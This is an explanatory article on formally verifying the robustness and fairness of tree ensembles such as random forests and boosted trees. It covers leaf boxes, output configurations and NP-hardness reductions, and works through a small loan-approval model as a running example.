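# Formal verification of robustness and fairness in decision-tree ensembles

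## What is a tree ensemble, and what does it mean to verify one?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees to reach one decision. Each tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions ("is the income below 40?") and returns a number. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two main kinds. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the model has a stated property, or finding an input that violates it. Most of the work concerns robustness, which means that a small change to an input does not change the decision, and fairness, which concerns the influence of attributes such as race, sex or age on the outcome.

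Tree ensembles are a common choice for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column an attribute. Lenders and insurers largely record information about people in this form. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) summarises workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. Those banks relied mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring, and used them alongside neural networks to detect fraud. Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, according to the annex from ECB Banking Supervision, though Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. They also found that none of the 13 lets a model keep learning after deployment. This matters for verification because a proof covers one fixed set of trees and stops applying if the bank changes them.

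Gradient-boosted trees were the strongest predictors on tables for about two decades, but Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, report that the best tabular foundation models now rank well ahead of them on two broad benchmarks, TabArena and BeyondArena. A tabular foundation model is a large pretrained neural network that reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the rest without further training. Tree ensembles are still worth studying because existing systems use them and because their structure is simple enough to analyse exactly. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, chose them for safety-critical software because of this simplicity, but warned that a large ensemble of simple trees may still be hard to verify.

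### Trees, forests and boosting

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right. The input eventually reaches a leaf, which holds a number called the leaf value. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) notes that yes-or-no attributes can be handled the same way, with a threshold of 0.5. Some trees combine several features in a single test, but the common software libraries build trees that test one feature at a time, and the verification methods for ensembles depend on this.

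A random forest grows each tree on its own random portion of the training data and averages the outputs. Gradient boosting works in sequence: each new tree tries to correct the errors that the earlier trees left, and the outputs add up. Boosted trees tend to be shallow, often between 2 and 10 questions deep, and make up for it in number. Once training is over the difference hardly matters to a verifier. As Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani observe, a boosted model is a sum of trees and a forest is the same sum divided by a constant. For an ensemble of M trees, the score of an input x is

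s(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_M(x),

where T₁(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in the first tree, and so on. In a two-class model the sign of the score gives the decision.

Software often implements the same sign rule in another form. A boosted classifier usually passes the score through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which yields a number between 0 and 1, and compares the result with 0.5. Since σ(0) = 0.5 and σ rises with s, this is equivalent to checking whether the score is above zero. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) uses a version of the random forest that averages the trees' outputs and compares the average with ½. Subtracting ½ from every leaf value makes the sum positive exactly when the original average exceeds ½, so these forests fit the sign rule too. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision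 Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) notes that the trees in the original random forest of 2001 voted instead of having their outputs summed. With two classes, however, a vote is itself a sum in which every leaf counts +1 or −1.

A small invented lender will serve as the example throughout. Its model receives an applicant's income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and a protected attribute g that is either 0 or 1. It has three trees:

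| Tree | Condition | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | income below 40 | −2 |
| | income 40 or more | +1 |
| Tree 2 | income 60 or more | +1 |
| | income below 60 and g = 0 | −1 |
| | income below 60 and g = 1 | +0.5 |
| Tree 3 | debt below 50 | +1 |
| | debt 50 or more | −1 |

A positive score means approval. An applicant with income 55, debt 40 and g = 0 gets +1 from Tree 1, −1 from Tree 2 and +1 from Tree 3, so the score is +1 and the lender approves the loan. If the model is a boosted classifier, its confidence in approval is σ(1), or about 0.73.

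### From leaves to boxes

The path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a list of conditions, each on a single feature. Together, these conditions restrict each feature to an interval, so the set of all inputs that reach the leaf is an axis-aligned box, called the leaf box.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple way to compute every leaf box of a tree. The root's box contains all inputs. Each question then changes only one interval. On the side below the threshold, the interval's upper end moves down to the threshold, and on the other side its lower end moves up to the threshold, unless that end is already further in. In Tree 2, the root box allows any income from 0 to 100, any debt and either value of g. The question about income 60 splits this box in two, and the question about g splits the lower-income box again. Debt never appears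 in Tree 2, so all three leaf boxes allow any debt. The method takes one pass through the tree, and the work is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf in each tree, so it lies in the overlap of those leaves' boxes. This overlap is also a box, because the overlap of several intervals is an interval. The applicant above lies in the box "income 40 or more" of Tree 1, the box "income below 60 and g = 0" of Tree 2 and the box "debt below 50" of Tree 3. Their overlap contains every applicant with g = 0, an income from 40 up to but not including 60, and a debt below 50. All of these applicants score +1.

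Zhao and colleagues state the general fact as a lemma, which says that the overlap boxes cover the whole input space, no two of them share a point, and the model's output is constant on each. The boxes cover the space and are disjoint because every input reaches exactly one leaf per tree and therefore belongs to exactly one combination of leaves. The output is constant on each box because the model adds up the same leaf values for every input in it. Since each tree has finitely many leaves, there are finitely many combinations, and a question about infinitely many possible applicants becomes a question about finitely many boxes. Neural networks generally cannot be reduced in this way. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that verification techniques for neural networks do not carry over directly to tree ensembles, whose output changes in steps.

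An output configuration is a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that some input reaches. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) defines OC(x) as the ordered list of leaves (l₁, …, l_M) that an input x reaches, and the ensemble's OC-space as the set of these lists over all inputs. The loan model has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of leaves, but not all of them are output configurations, because no applicant can reach both the −2 leaf of Tree 1, which requires an income below 40, and the income-60 leaf of Tree 2, which requires at least 60. Other papers use different names for the same idea. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call them equivalence classes, Zhao and colleagues call them path tuples, and Chen and colleagues use "valid tuples" for the combinations within reach of one particular input. *OC-space*, a 2026 conference paper, formulates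 a wide range of verification tasks as searches through this set.

### Properties of one input, a pair and a population

Let f(x) be the decision on input x. Robustness concerns the surroundings of one given input. The model is robust at x with radius r when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single feature. If an applicant's income changes by 3 and their debt by 8, the distance is 8. This is the most common measure of distance in the literature on trees. The minimal perturbation, r*, is the smallest distance from x to an input with a different decision. Finding r* is nearly interchangeable with answering the yes-or-no question for a given radius, because a method that answers the question can be used to approximate r* by binary search, halving the range of candidate radii at each step.

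Global robustness requires a model to be robust at every input at once. In its plain form, this is impossible for any model that draws a line somewhere along a numerical feature, because neighbouring inputs on either side of the line get different decisions. For example, an applicant with income 55, g = 0 and debt 49.9 gets a loan, while an otherwise identical applicant with debt 50 does not. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore restrict the property to inputs at some distance from the decision boundary. Zhao and colleagues, following earlier work on neural networks, restrict it to inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold κ. Both applicants in the example have a confidence of 0.73 (their scores are +1 and −1), so the property would not apply to them at κ = 0.8.

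Sensitivity concerns a pair of inputs, neither of them given in advance. Following Ahmad and colleagues, a model is sensitive to a set S of features when there exist inputs x and x′ such that

x and x′ agree on every feature outside S, and f(x) ≠ f(x′).

If S contains protected features, such a pair violates individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly, because two people who differ only in the protected attribute receive different decisions. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) calls this causal discrimination. For the loan model, S is {g}. Switching g from 0 to 1 for the applicant with income 55 and debt 40 raises the score from +1 to +2.5, so the decision stays the same. This rules out a violation for that pair, but sensitivity concerns all pairs. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg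 and colleagues (2026) stress how much this changes the task, since checking sensitivity requires searching the whole input space rather than the area around one point, as in local robustness.

The basic definition of sensitivity counts any flip in the decision, whether the score changes a little or a lot. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of a two-tree model that recommends television shows. One pair of inputs that differ in a single feature have scores of −1.1 and 0.7, so an unsure "no" becomes an unsure "yes". Another such pair have scores of 10.1 and −9.9, so a confident "yes" becomes a confident "no". To find only cases like the second, they add a parameter p and require σ(s(x)) ≥ 0.5 + p for one input and σ(s(x′)) ≤ 0.5 − p for the other. Zhao and colleagues instead loosen the definition by letting the unprotected features differ too, each within a small tolerance. They argue that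 a model should not treat two people very differently because their incomes differ by a few cents. Ahmad and colleagues also caution that sensitivity is only one of many competing definitions of fairness.

Devos and colleagues (2020) write robustness and sensitivity as the same optimisation problem, which is to choose inputs that satisfy given constraints and make a score, or the difference between two scores, as large as possible. An input that the model rejects is robust if the largest score within the radius around it is still negative. The fairness check maximises s(x₂) − s(x₁) over pairs of inputs that differ only in a chosen attribute.

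Group fairness is different in kind, because it concerns rates in a population. Its best-known form, demographic parity, asks for equal approval rates:

P(f(X) = approve | g = 0) = P(f(X) = approve | g = 1),

where X is an applicant drawn at random. In practice one usually allows a gap of at most some tolerance τ between the two sides. The definition needs something that robustness and sensitivity do without, a probability distribution over applicants, and the verdict can change with the distribution while the trees stay the same. Suppose that everyone who applies earns 60 or more. Every score is then at least 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, the lender approves everybody, and parity holds perfectly, whatever the model would have done to poorer applicants. The reverse can happen as well. A model that never looks at g has no sensitive pair, yet its approval rates will differ if one group has lower incomes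 on average. Proving one kind of fairness therefore settles nothing about the other, and the techniques differ too: Naik and colleagues remark that existing counting methods for group fairness do not extend to sensitivity.

### Testing and proof

Testing means running the model on selected inputs and inspecting its decisions. It can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none, and the selected inputs can cover only a small fraction of a tree ensemble's output configurations. For example, Devos and colleagues (2022) trained a boosted ensemble on the standard benchmark California housing dataset, which has eight features and about 20,600 examples. The ensemble had only eight trees, each at most five questions deep, yet they counted 385,214 output configurations. Even if every example fell into a different configuration, the dataset would cover just over 5% of them.

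For the loan applicant, raising the debt from 40 to 50 switches Tree 3 to −1, which lowers the score to −1 and changes the decision to a rejection. This is a counterexample to robustness at radius 10, so r* is at most 10. Searches for counterexamples, known as adversarial attacks, give only upper bounds on r*, because they might miss a closer counterexample. To prove a lower bound, as a verifier does, we need an argument that covers every nearby applicant. If income and debt each change by less than 10, income stays above 45, so Tree 1 still gives +1, and debt stays below 50, so Tree 3 still gives +1. Tree 2 never gives less than −1, so the score is at least +1 and the approval stands. This shows that r* is at least 10, and since it is also at most 10, it is exactly 10.

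Programs can carry out such arguments, often by searching for a counterexample. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies this method to models that predict the sideways sliding of ground in earthquakes. A solver receives the negation of the desired property and the physical ranges of the inputs. Any input that satisfies the negation is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. One property in the study was monotonicity, meaning that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted score. Checking this on the whole ensemble took 480 seconds. A sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing, so the solver then checked the 100 trees separately, in under a second each.

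The same method works by hand on the loan model. The outputs of Trees 1 and 2 never fall as income rises, for either value of g, and Tree 3 does not use income. Checking each tree once therefore proves, for infinitely many pairs of applicants, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

The tree-by-tree check can also fail to confirm a property that holds. Suppose that when income passes 70, one tree's output drops by 1 and another's rises by 2. The sum rises, but the check cannot confirm the property because one tree drops. Such a check is sound but not complete. A verifier is sound if it never declares that a property holds when it does not, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement for every formal method, whereas designers often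 accept incompleteness, in the form of false alarms or inconclusive results, in exchange for speed. Aviation certification rules, which they describe as having admitted formal proofs alongside massive test campaigns since the 2010s, require sound methods.

Soundness has some small print. Urban and Miné note that many verifiers for neural networks reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds its results, and a guarantee about the former need not hold for the latter. The problem exists for trees as well, because rounding can push a score that is very close to zero across the threshold. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani deal with it by having their tool compute with the same 32-bit numbers as the libraries that trained the models, and in the same order of operations. (The loan model is safe here, since a computer can store and add all of its leaf values exactly.)

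Completeness is possible because the boxes are finite in number. A program could check every box, or every pair of boxes, and always finish with the right answer on robustness or sensitivity. But this could take a very long time, because both problems are NP-hard.

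## Why is verification NP-hard, and which cases are easy?

NP-hardness describes how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the input's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that efficient algorithms can answer. The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. The question "does this model approve anyone at all?" is similar, because finding an approved applicant may take a long time, but running the model once on that applicant proves the answer is yes.

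A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The usual proof of hardness is a reduction, which quickly translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. An efficient algorithm for the new problem would then give one for the old problem.

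Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, so nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack efficient algorithms. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that month. A stronger belief, the exponential time hypothesis of 1999, held that the time needed for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, although Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only beyond 10^10000 variables. So if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard verification problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not follow that the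 time must grow exponentially.

### A formula written as trees

A 3-SAT formula has variables that are either true or false, and clauses that each join three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, translated this question into one about tree ensembles.

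The construction has one feature per variable and one tree per clause. A feature above 0.5 means that its variable is true. Each tree tests its clause's three variables in turn, and the input reaches a leaf with the value +1 as soon as one of them makes the clause true. If none does, the input reaches the one remaining leaf, which has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses.

An input that satisfies all m clauses gets +1 from every tree, so its score is m. If any clause is false, its tree contributes −m and the other m − 1 trees together contribute at most m − 1, so the score is at most −1. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

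Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c) and (a or not b or not c).

It has three clauses, so the ensemble has three trees and each tree has one leaf with the value −3. The table lists all eight assignments, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| a | b | c | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
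| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

Five rows have a positive score, so the formula is satisfiable. With 100 variables, the table would need about 10^30 rows, even though the ensemble might have only a few hundred trees with four leaves each.

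Finding an input that reaches a +1 leaf in any one of these trees is easy, but finding one that does so in all of them is hard because the trees share variables and their conditions can conflict. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the difficulty to adding trees together. It studies how hard it is to explain an ensemble's decisions, which involves many of the same questions as verification, and finds that the problem remains hard even when every tree has a constant size.

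### Robustness and the coNP side

The reduction concerns whether an approved input exists anywhere in the input space, whereas robustness concerns only inputs within a given radius of a starting input. To extend the reduction to robustness, we set the three variables in the first clause so that the clause is false, and give the other variables any values. This starting input has a negative score. We then place every feature close to its threshold, at 0.49 for "false" and 0.51 for "true". Within a radius of 0.02, every feature can take either truth value, so the search covers all assignments. The model is therefore robust at this input exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

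In the example, the starting input could be (0.49, 0.49, 0.49), which makes the first clause false and scores −1. Raising b to 0.51 gives the third row of the table and a score of +3, so the model is not robust there. The construction works for any radius if the features start close enough to their thresholds. The number of thresholds within the radius matters more than the radius. Finding the minimal perturbation is at least as hard. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the hardness does not depend on the distance measure, because finding the nearest input with a different decision always includes finding some such input.

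Deciding whether a counterexample exists is a problem in NP. Deciding whether a model is robust is the complementary problem, so it is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. A counterexample is a short proof that a model is not robust, but no known type of short proof works for every robust model. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, some robust ensembles have no short proof of robustness.

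Bassan and colleagues determine the exact complexity of two problems closely related to robustness in tree ensembles. Deciding whether the decision always stays the same when some features are fixed and the others can take any value is coNP-complete. It is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most k features can flip the decision, which is the minimal perturbation problem with distance measured by the number of changed features. Papers on verification often call both coNP-hard and NP-hard problems NP-hard. The distinction does not affect whether an efficient algorithm exists, since an algorithm for either kind of problem would also solve the complementary problem by reversing its answer.

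### Sensitivity, even for trees with one question

A sensitive pair consists of two inputs that agree on every unprotected feature, so finding an approved input is no longer enough. Ahmad and colleagues therefore added a new variable to the formula and a clause that is true only when that variable is true. In the example, the new variable is g, the protected attribute. The formula now has four clauses, so each tree's bad leaf has the value −4, and the new tree gives +1 if g = 1 and −4 if g = 0.

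With g = 0, the score is at most −4 + 3 = −1, so the model rejects everyone. With g = 1, the score is +4 if a, b and c satisfy the original formula and at most −1 otherwise. Switching g therefore changes the decision for somebody exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For example, a person with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0 scores −1 with g = 0 but +4 with g = 1.

This proves that sensitivity is NP-hard for a single protected feature. Ahmad and colleagues extended the result to any fixed number of protected features by adding dummy features that don't affect the score. A variation of the proof covers the case where all features may change. The problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because a sensitive pair can be checked in polynomial time. The version with a confidence margin is no easier, because it includes the plain problem as the case where the margin is zero.

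The trees in this proof have depth three, with one level for each variable in a clause. The proof does not work for shallower trees, because clauses with two variables give 2-SAT, which can be solved efficiently. Ahmad and colleagues left the shallower cases open. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (2026), Varshney, Gupta and colleagues then proved that deciding sensitivity to a single feature is NP-hard even when every tree has depth one.

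Another hardness proof starts from subset sum, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some of the given whole numbers add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number becomes a tree that tests one yes-or-no feature and returns either 0 or the number. One more tree tests the protected attribute g and returns −11.5 if g = 0 and −10.5 if g = 1. An input that selects 3 and 8 gets 11 from the number trees, so its score is −0.5 with g = 0 and +0.5 with g = 1. Any other total differs from 11 by at least 1, so the score has the same sign for both values of g. The model is therefore sensitive to g exactly when some subset adds up to the target.

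This hardness depends on the numbers being large. When they are small, subset sum can be solved quickly by keeping a list of reachable totals and extending it one number at a time. The same method makes sensitivity easy to verify for one-question trees if all leaf values are small multiples of a common unit. For the trees built from 3-SAT, the problem stays hard even with small leaf values, since their leaves need only the values +1 and −m.

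Varshney and colleagues also found an easy case, solvable in polynomial time, in which every tree has a single split and the number of unprotected features is bounded. For each protected feature, the algorithm computes the smallest and largest total that the trees splitting on it can contribute. It then tries every combination of outputs from the remaining trees, which is feasible because those trees use few features. This result seldom helps with fairness checks, which usually involve one or two protected attributes and many unprotected ones.

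### Approval rates and counting

The same trees show why exact group fairness is even harder to verify. If each feature in the 3-SAT ensemble is independently true or false with equal probability, each of the eight assignments has probability 1/8, and the approval rate is 5/8. In general, with v variables, the approval rate times 2^v is the number of satisfying assignments, so computing the rate exactly is at least as hard as counting them.

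Counting problems like this belong to a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions. The count is at least as informative as the yes-or-no answer, because it is zero exactly when no solution exists. Counting satisfying assignments is among the hardest problems in #P, so computing an approval rate exactly is #P-hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for tree ensembles, it is #P-complete to find the share of inputs that keep the same decision when some features may be fixed. With no features fixed, this share gives the approval rate.

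Group fairness compares two such rates. If a is the protected attribute in the example, the model approves three of the four assignments with a = 1 and two of the four with a = 0, a gap of 25 percentage points. Computing the gap is hard in general, as the ensemble with the extra attribute g from the sensitivity proof shows. That ensemble approves nobody with g = 0, and with g = 1 it approves exactly the satisfying assignments. Its gap is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^v.

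Deciding whether the gap is at most some tolerance τ is still hard, because a binary search over τ finds the exact count with v + 1 such questions. Even the case τ = 0 is hard, since this ensemble has perfect parity exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

In practice, counting is also much harder than searching. Naik and colleagues observe that satisfiability solvers routinely handle millions of variables, whereas solution counters manage far fewer. Computing an exact rate is hard when the distribution covers exponentially many inputs. A lender that only wants the approval rates among last year's applicants can run the model on each of them and count the approvals.

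### A single tree

For a single tree, all of these questions have efficient algorithms because each leaf can be examined separately. Chen and colleagues compute the tree's minimal perturbation from its leaf boxes. For every leaf with a different decision, they measure how far each feature of the input would have to move to enter the leaf's box. This movement is zero if the feature already lies in the box's interval, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearer end. The largest movement is the distance to the box, and the smallest distance over all such leaves is r*.

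Suppose the lender used only Tree 2, and take the applicant with income 55 and g = 0. This applicant reaches the leaf with the value −1. If g stays the same, the nearest leaf with a positive value is for incomes of 60 or more, so r* is 5. If g may also change, the leaf for g = 1 is only 1 away. The result depends on the scales of the features, because a change of 1 in g moves the applicant to the other group, while a change of 1 in income hardly matters.

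Chen and colleagues also avoid computing all the boxes first by updating the distance on the way down the tree, which makes the time proportional to the number of nodes alone. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the search takes linear time under other measures of distance too. Only the rule for combining the movements of the individual features changes.

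To check a single tree for sensitivity, one compares pairs of leaves. If two leaves have different decisions and their boxes overlap in every unprotected feature, a sensitive pair exists, with one input in each box. A tree with n leaves has fewer than n² pairs to check. To find the approval rate under a uniform distribution, one adds up the volumes of the boxes with positive values. If incomes are uniform between 0 and 100 and the two groups are equally large, Tree 2 alone would approve 40% of applicants through the high-income leaf and 30% through the leaf for g = 1, or 70% in total.

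### Why overlapping in pairs is enough

Chen and colleagues turn verifying an ensemble's robustness into a graph problem. Each point in the graph is a leaf whose box comes within the given radius of the input, and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree are never joined, because their boxes are disjoint.

A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. In an ensemble of K trees, a clique of K leaves must contain one leaf from each tree. Chen and colleagues show that these cliques are exactly the output configurations reachable from the input. The model is therefore robust unless some clique of K leaves has a total value that changes the decision.

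Within a radius of 10, the loan applicant with income 55, debt 40 and g = 0 can reach one leaf of Tree 1, all three leaves of Tree 2 and both leaves of Tree 3. Every pair of these leaves from different trees overlaps, so there are 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 cliques. The lowest total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which belongs to a rejected applicant with a debt of 50.

This requires that boxes that overlap in pairs also have a point in common, which we can prove one feature at a time. On a single feature, each box is an interval. Let L be the largest lower end and R the smallest upper end. The interval that starts at L overlaps the interval that ends at R, so L lies below R. Any value between L and R is above every lower end and below every upper end, so it lies in all the intervals. Choosing such a value for every feature gives a point that lies in all the boxes.

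Other shapes do not have this property. For example, three strips can be tilted to form a triangle so that every two cross but no point lies in all three. Trees that test several features in one question produce slanted regions like these, which is one reason verification methods rely on each question testing a single feature.

The proof also requires the set of inputs within a given radius to be a box, so that it can be treated like the others. This holds when distance means the largest change in any feature, but not when it means straight-line distance. For example, suppose one leaf requires moving the first feature by 0.8 and another requires moving the second feature by 0.8. With a straight-line radius of 1, each leaf is within reach and their boxes may overlap, but the nearest input in both is about 1.13 away.

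### How many combinations there can be

From the graph, Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the time that exact verification takes. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, it is

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The O notation leaves out constant factors. The n^K part is the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The (2Kn)^d part comes from a theorem about graphs of boxes, but a grid shows roughly why it holds. The ensemble has at most Kn leaf boxes, and each has two ends on every feature's axis. These ends cut each axis into about 2Kn pieces, dividing the input space into about (2Kn)^d cells. The score is constant within a cell, so testing one input per cell would be enough.

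For 100 trees with 64 leaves each (the maximum for a tree with six levels of questions), the n^K bound is about 10^180. With two features, the (2Kn)^d bound is about 1.6 × 10^8 cells, which a computer can easily check. With eight features, it is about 7 × 10^32, and a machine that checked a billion cells per second would need more than 10^16 years. The (2Kn)^d bound is smaller than the n^K bound only up to 43 features.

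Both bounds are loose. The 100 trees contain at most 6,300 thresholds, since a tree with 64 leaves has 63 splits. If these thresholds are divided among the eight features in the way that produces the most cells, the grid has about 1.5 × 10^23 cells. That is several billion times fewer than 7 × 10^32, but still far too many to check.

The bounds show that exact verification takes polynomial time when either the number of features or the number of trees is fixed. Fixing the number of trees has limited practical value because that number appears in the exponent of the running time. Bassan and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm for the coNP-complete question above has a running time bounded by a fixed power of the input size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of trees. They do find such an algorithm when the number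 of leaves per tree is also bounded. They conclude that, for the same task, a few deep trees are easier to analyse than many shallow ones.

Ahmad and colleagues remark that sensitivity stays NP-hard if the number of trees is fixed and only their depth varies. This conflicts with the bound if one measures a model by its number of leaves, because there are at most n^(2K) pairs of leaf combinations, which is polynomial in n for a fixed number of trees K. The remark could hold only if one measured a tree by its depth, since the number of leaves can double with each level. According to both papers, the problem is easy when the number of trees and their depth are both fixed.

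### One-split trees and the choice of distance

A decision stump is a tree with a single question, so it depends on just one feature. An ensemble of stumps is therefore a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature. Whether robustness is easy to verify then depends on the distance measure.

Suppose an applicant has a score of +8 and three features can lower it. The first has a threshold 6 units away, and crossing it lowers the score by 7. The other two each have a threshold 5 units away, and crossing it lowers the score by 5.

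If distance means the largest change in any feature, each feature can move independently. At a radius of 5, the two nearer features both cross their thresholds and the score falls to −2. In general, a program can find the lowest score by adding up the lowest contribution each feature can make within the radius. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to do this exactly for T trees in time proportional to T log T, mostly spent sorting the thresholds.

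If distance is the number of features changed, the program ranks the features by how much each can lower the score and picks the top ones, up to the number of changes allowed. With two changes allowed, the applicant's score falls by 7 + 5 = 12, to −4. Wang and colleagues show that this method is also efficient.

The task becomes hard when the features share one budget. Let distance be the sum of all changes and let the radius be 10. Crossing the threshold worth 7 uses 6 units and leaves 4, which is too little for either of the others, so the score stops at +1. Crossing the two thresholds worth 5 uses exactly 10 units and brings the score to −2. A program that always took the most valuable change first would miss this counterexample. The best choice is a knapsack problem, in which one packs items of different weights and values into a bag with limited capacity. Wang and colleagues use it to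 prove that exact verification of one-split trees is NP-complete for every distance of the type

‖x′ − x‖_p = (|x′₁ − x₁|^p + … + |x′_d − x_d|^p)^(1/p)

with p above 0 and finite. The sum of changes is the case p = 1 and the straight-line distance is the case p = 2. As with subset sum, the problem is easy if the numbers are small. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* uses a similar argument for large-spread ensembles, whose structure is restricted to make verification easier: *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that they too remain NP-hard to verify when p is finite.

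For deeper trees, Wang and colleagues list exact verification as NP-complete for every ℓp distance. They say the hard cases start at depth 2, although the trees of Kantchelian and colleagues have depth 3. Depth 2 is indeed enough, because it is NP-complete to decide whether some assignment satisfies at least t clauses of a formula with two variables per clause. For each clause, a depth-2 tree can return 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. With a constant of −t + 0.5 added, the ensemble's score is positive exactly when the assignment satisfies at least t clauses.

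One-split trees also show that robustness can be easier to verify than sensitivity for the same model. Robustness with the largest-change distance is easy because the worst value of each feature can be chosen separately. Sensitivity is NP-hard because both members of the pair must share the same unprotected values. The contributions of these values must add up to a total in the narrow range where changing the protected attribute flips the decision, and pushing each feature to its extreme does not help to reach that range.

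### Worst cases and trained models

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can verify every ensemble efficiently. It does not show which ensembles are slow to verify, or that a bank's model is one of them. The trees in the proofs are built to encode logical formulas, whereas the splits in trained trees are selected to fit data. Kantchelian and colleagues note right after their proof that the ensembles produced by common training methods may be easy in practice.

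Verification time varies widely across trained models. Chen and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact optimisation method, to find minimal perturbations for boosted ensembles. The method took an average of 0.012 seconds per input on a breast cancer dataset and 68 minutes on HIGGS, a particle physics dataset. It gave exact answers in both cases, but at over an hour per input, checking thousands of applicants would be impractical.

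The number of trees does not predict the difficulty well. Ahmad and colleagues tested sensitivity to one feature at a time, with a confidence margin. A model with 200 trees of depth 6, trained on randomly generated data, took about 16 seconds per feature on average. A HIGGS model with only 100 trees, but of depth 8 and with 28 features, took about 20 minutes per feature on average, and some features exceeded the one-hour limit. Varshney and colleagues have since handled ensembles with up to 800 trees of depth 8. These results do not guarantee similar performance on other models.

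Trained ensembles also have far fewer output configurations than the n^K bound allows. The California housing model has 385,214, while the bound is 32^8, or about 1.1 trillion.

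## How are all the possible leaf combinations listed?

Enumeration algorithms add one tree at a time and discard a combination of leaves as soon as no input can reach all of them. Building every full combination first and discarding the impossible ones afterwards would never finish for 100 trees with 64 leaves each. If a leaf of the first tree and a leaf of the second have no input in common, every full combination containing both is impossible. In an ensemble of this size, discarding one such pair rules out about 10^177 full combinations.

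The algorithm first intersects each leaf box of the first tree with every leaf box of the second. It keeps the overlaps that are not empty, intersects those with the leaf boxes of the third tree, and so on. The pseudocode below starts from a single box that contains all inputs, so its first pass produces the leaf boxes of the first tree.

```
list = [ (no leaves, box of all inputs, score 0) ]
for each tree T:
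    new_list = [ ]
    for each (leaves, box, score) in list:
        for each leaf L of T:
            overlap = box ∩ box(L)
            if overlap is not empty:
                add (leaves + L, overlap, score + value(L)) to new_list
    list = new_list
```

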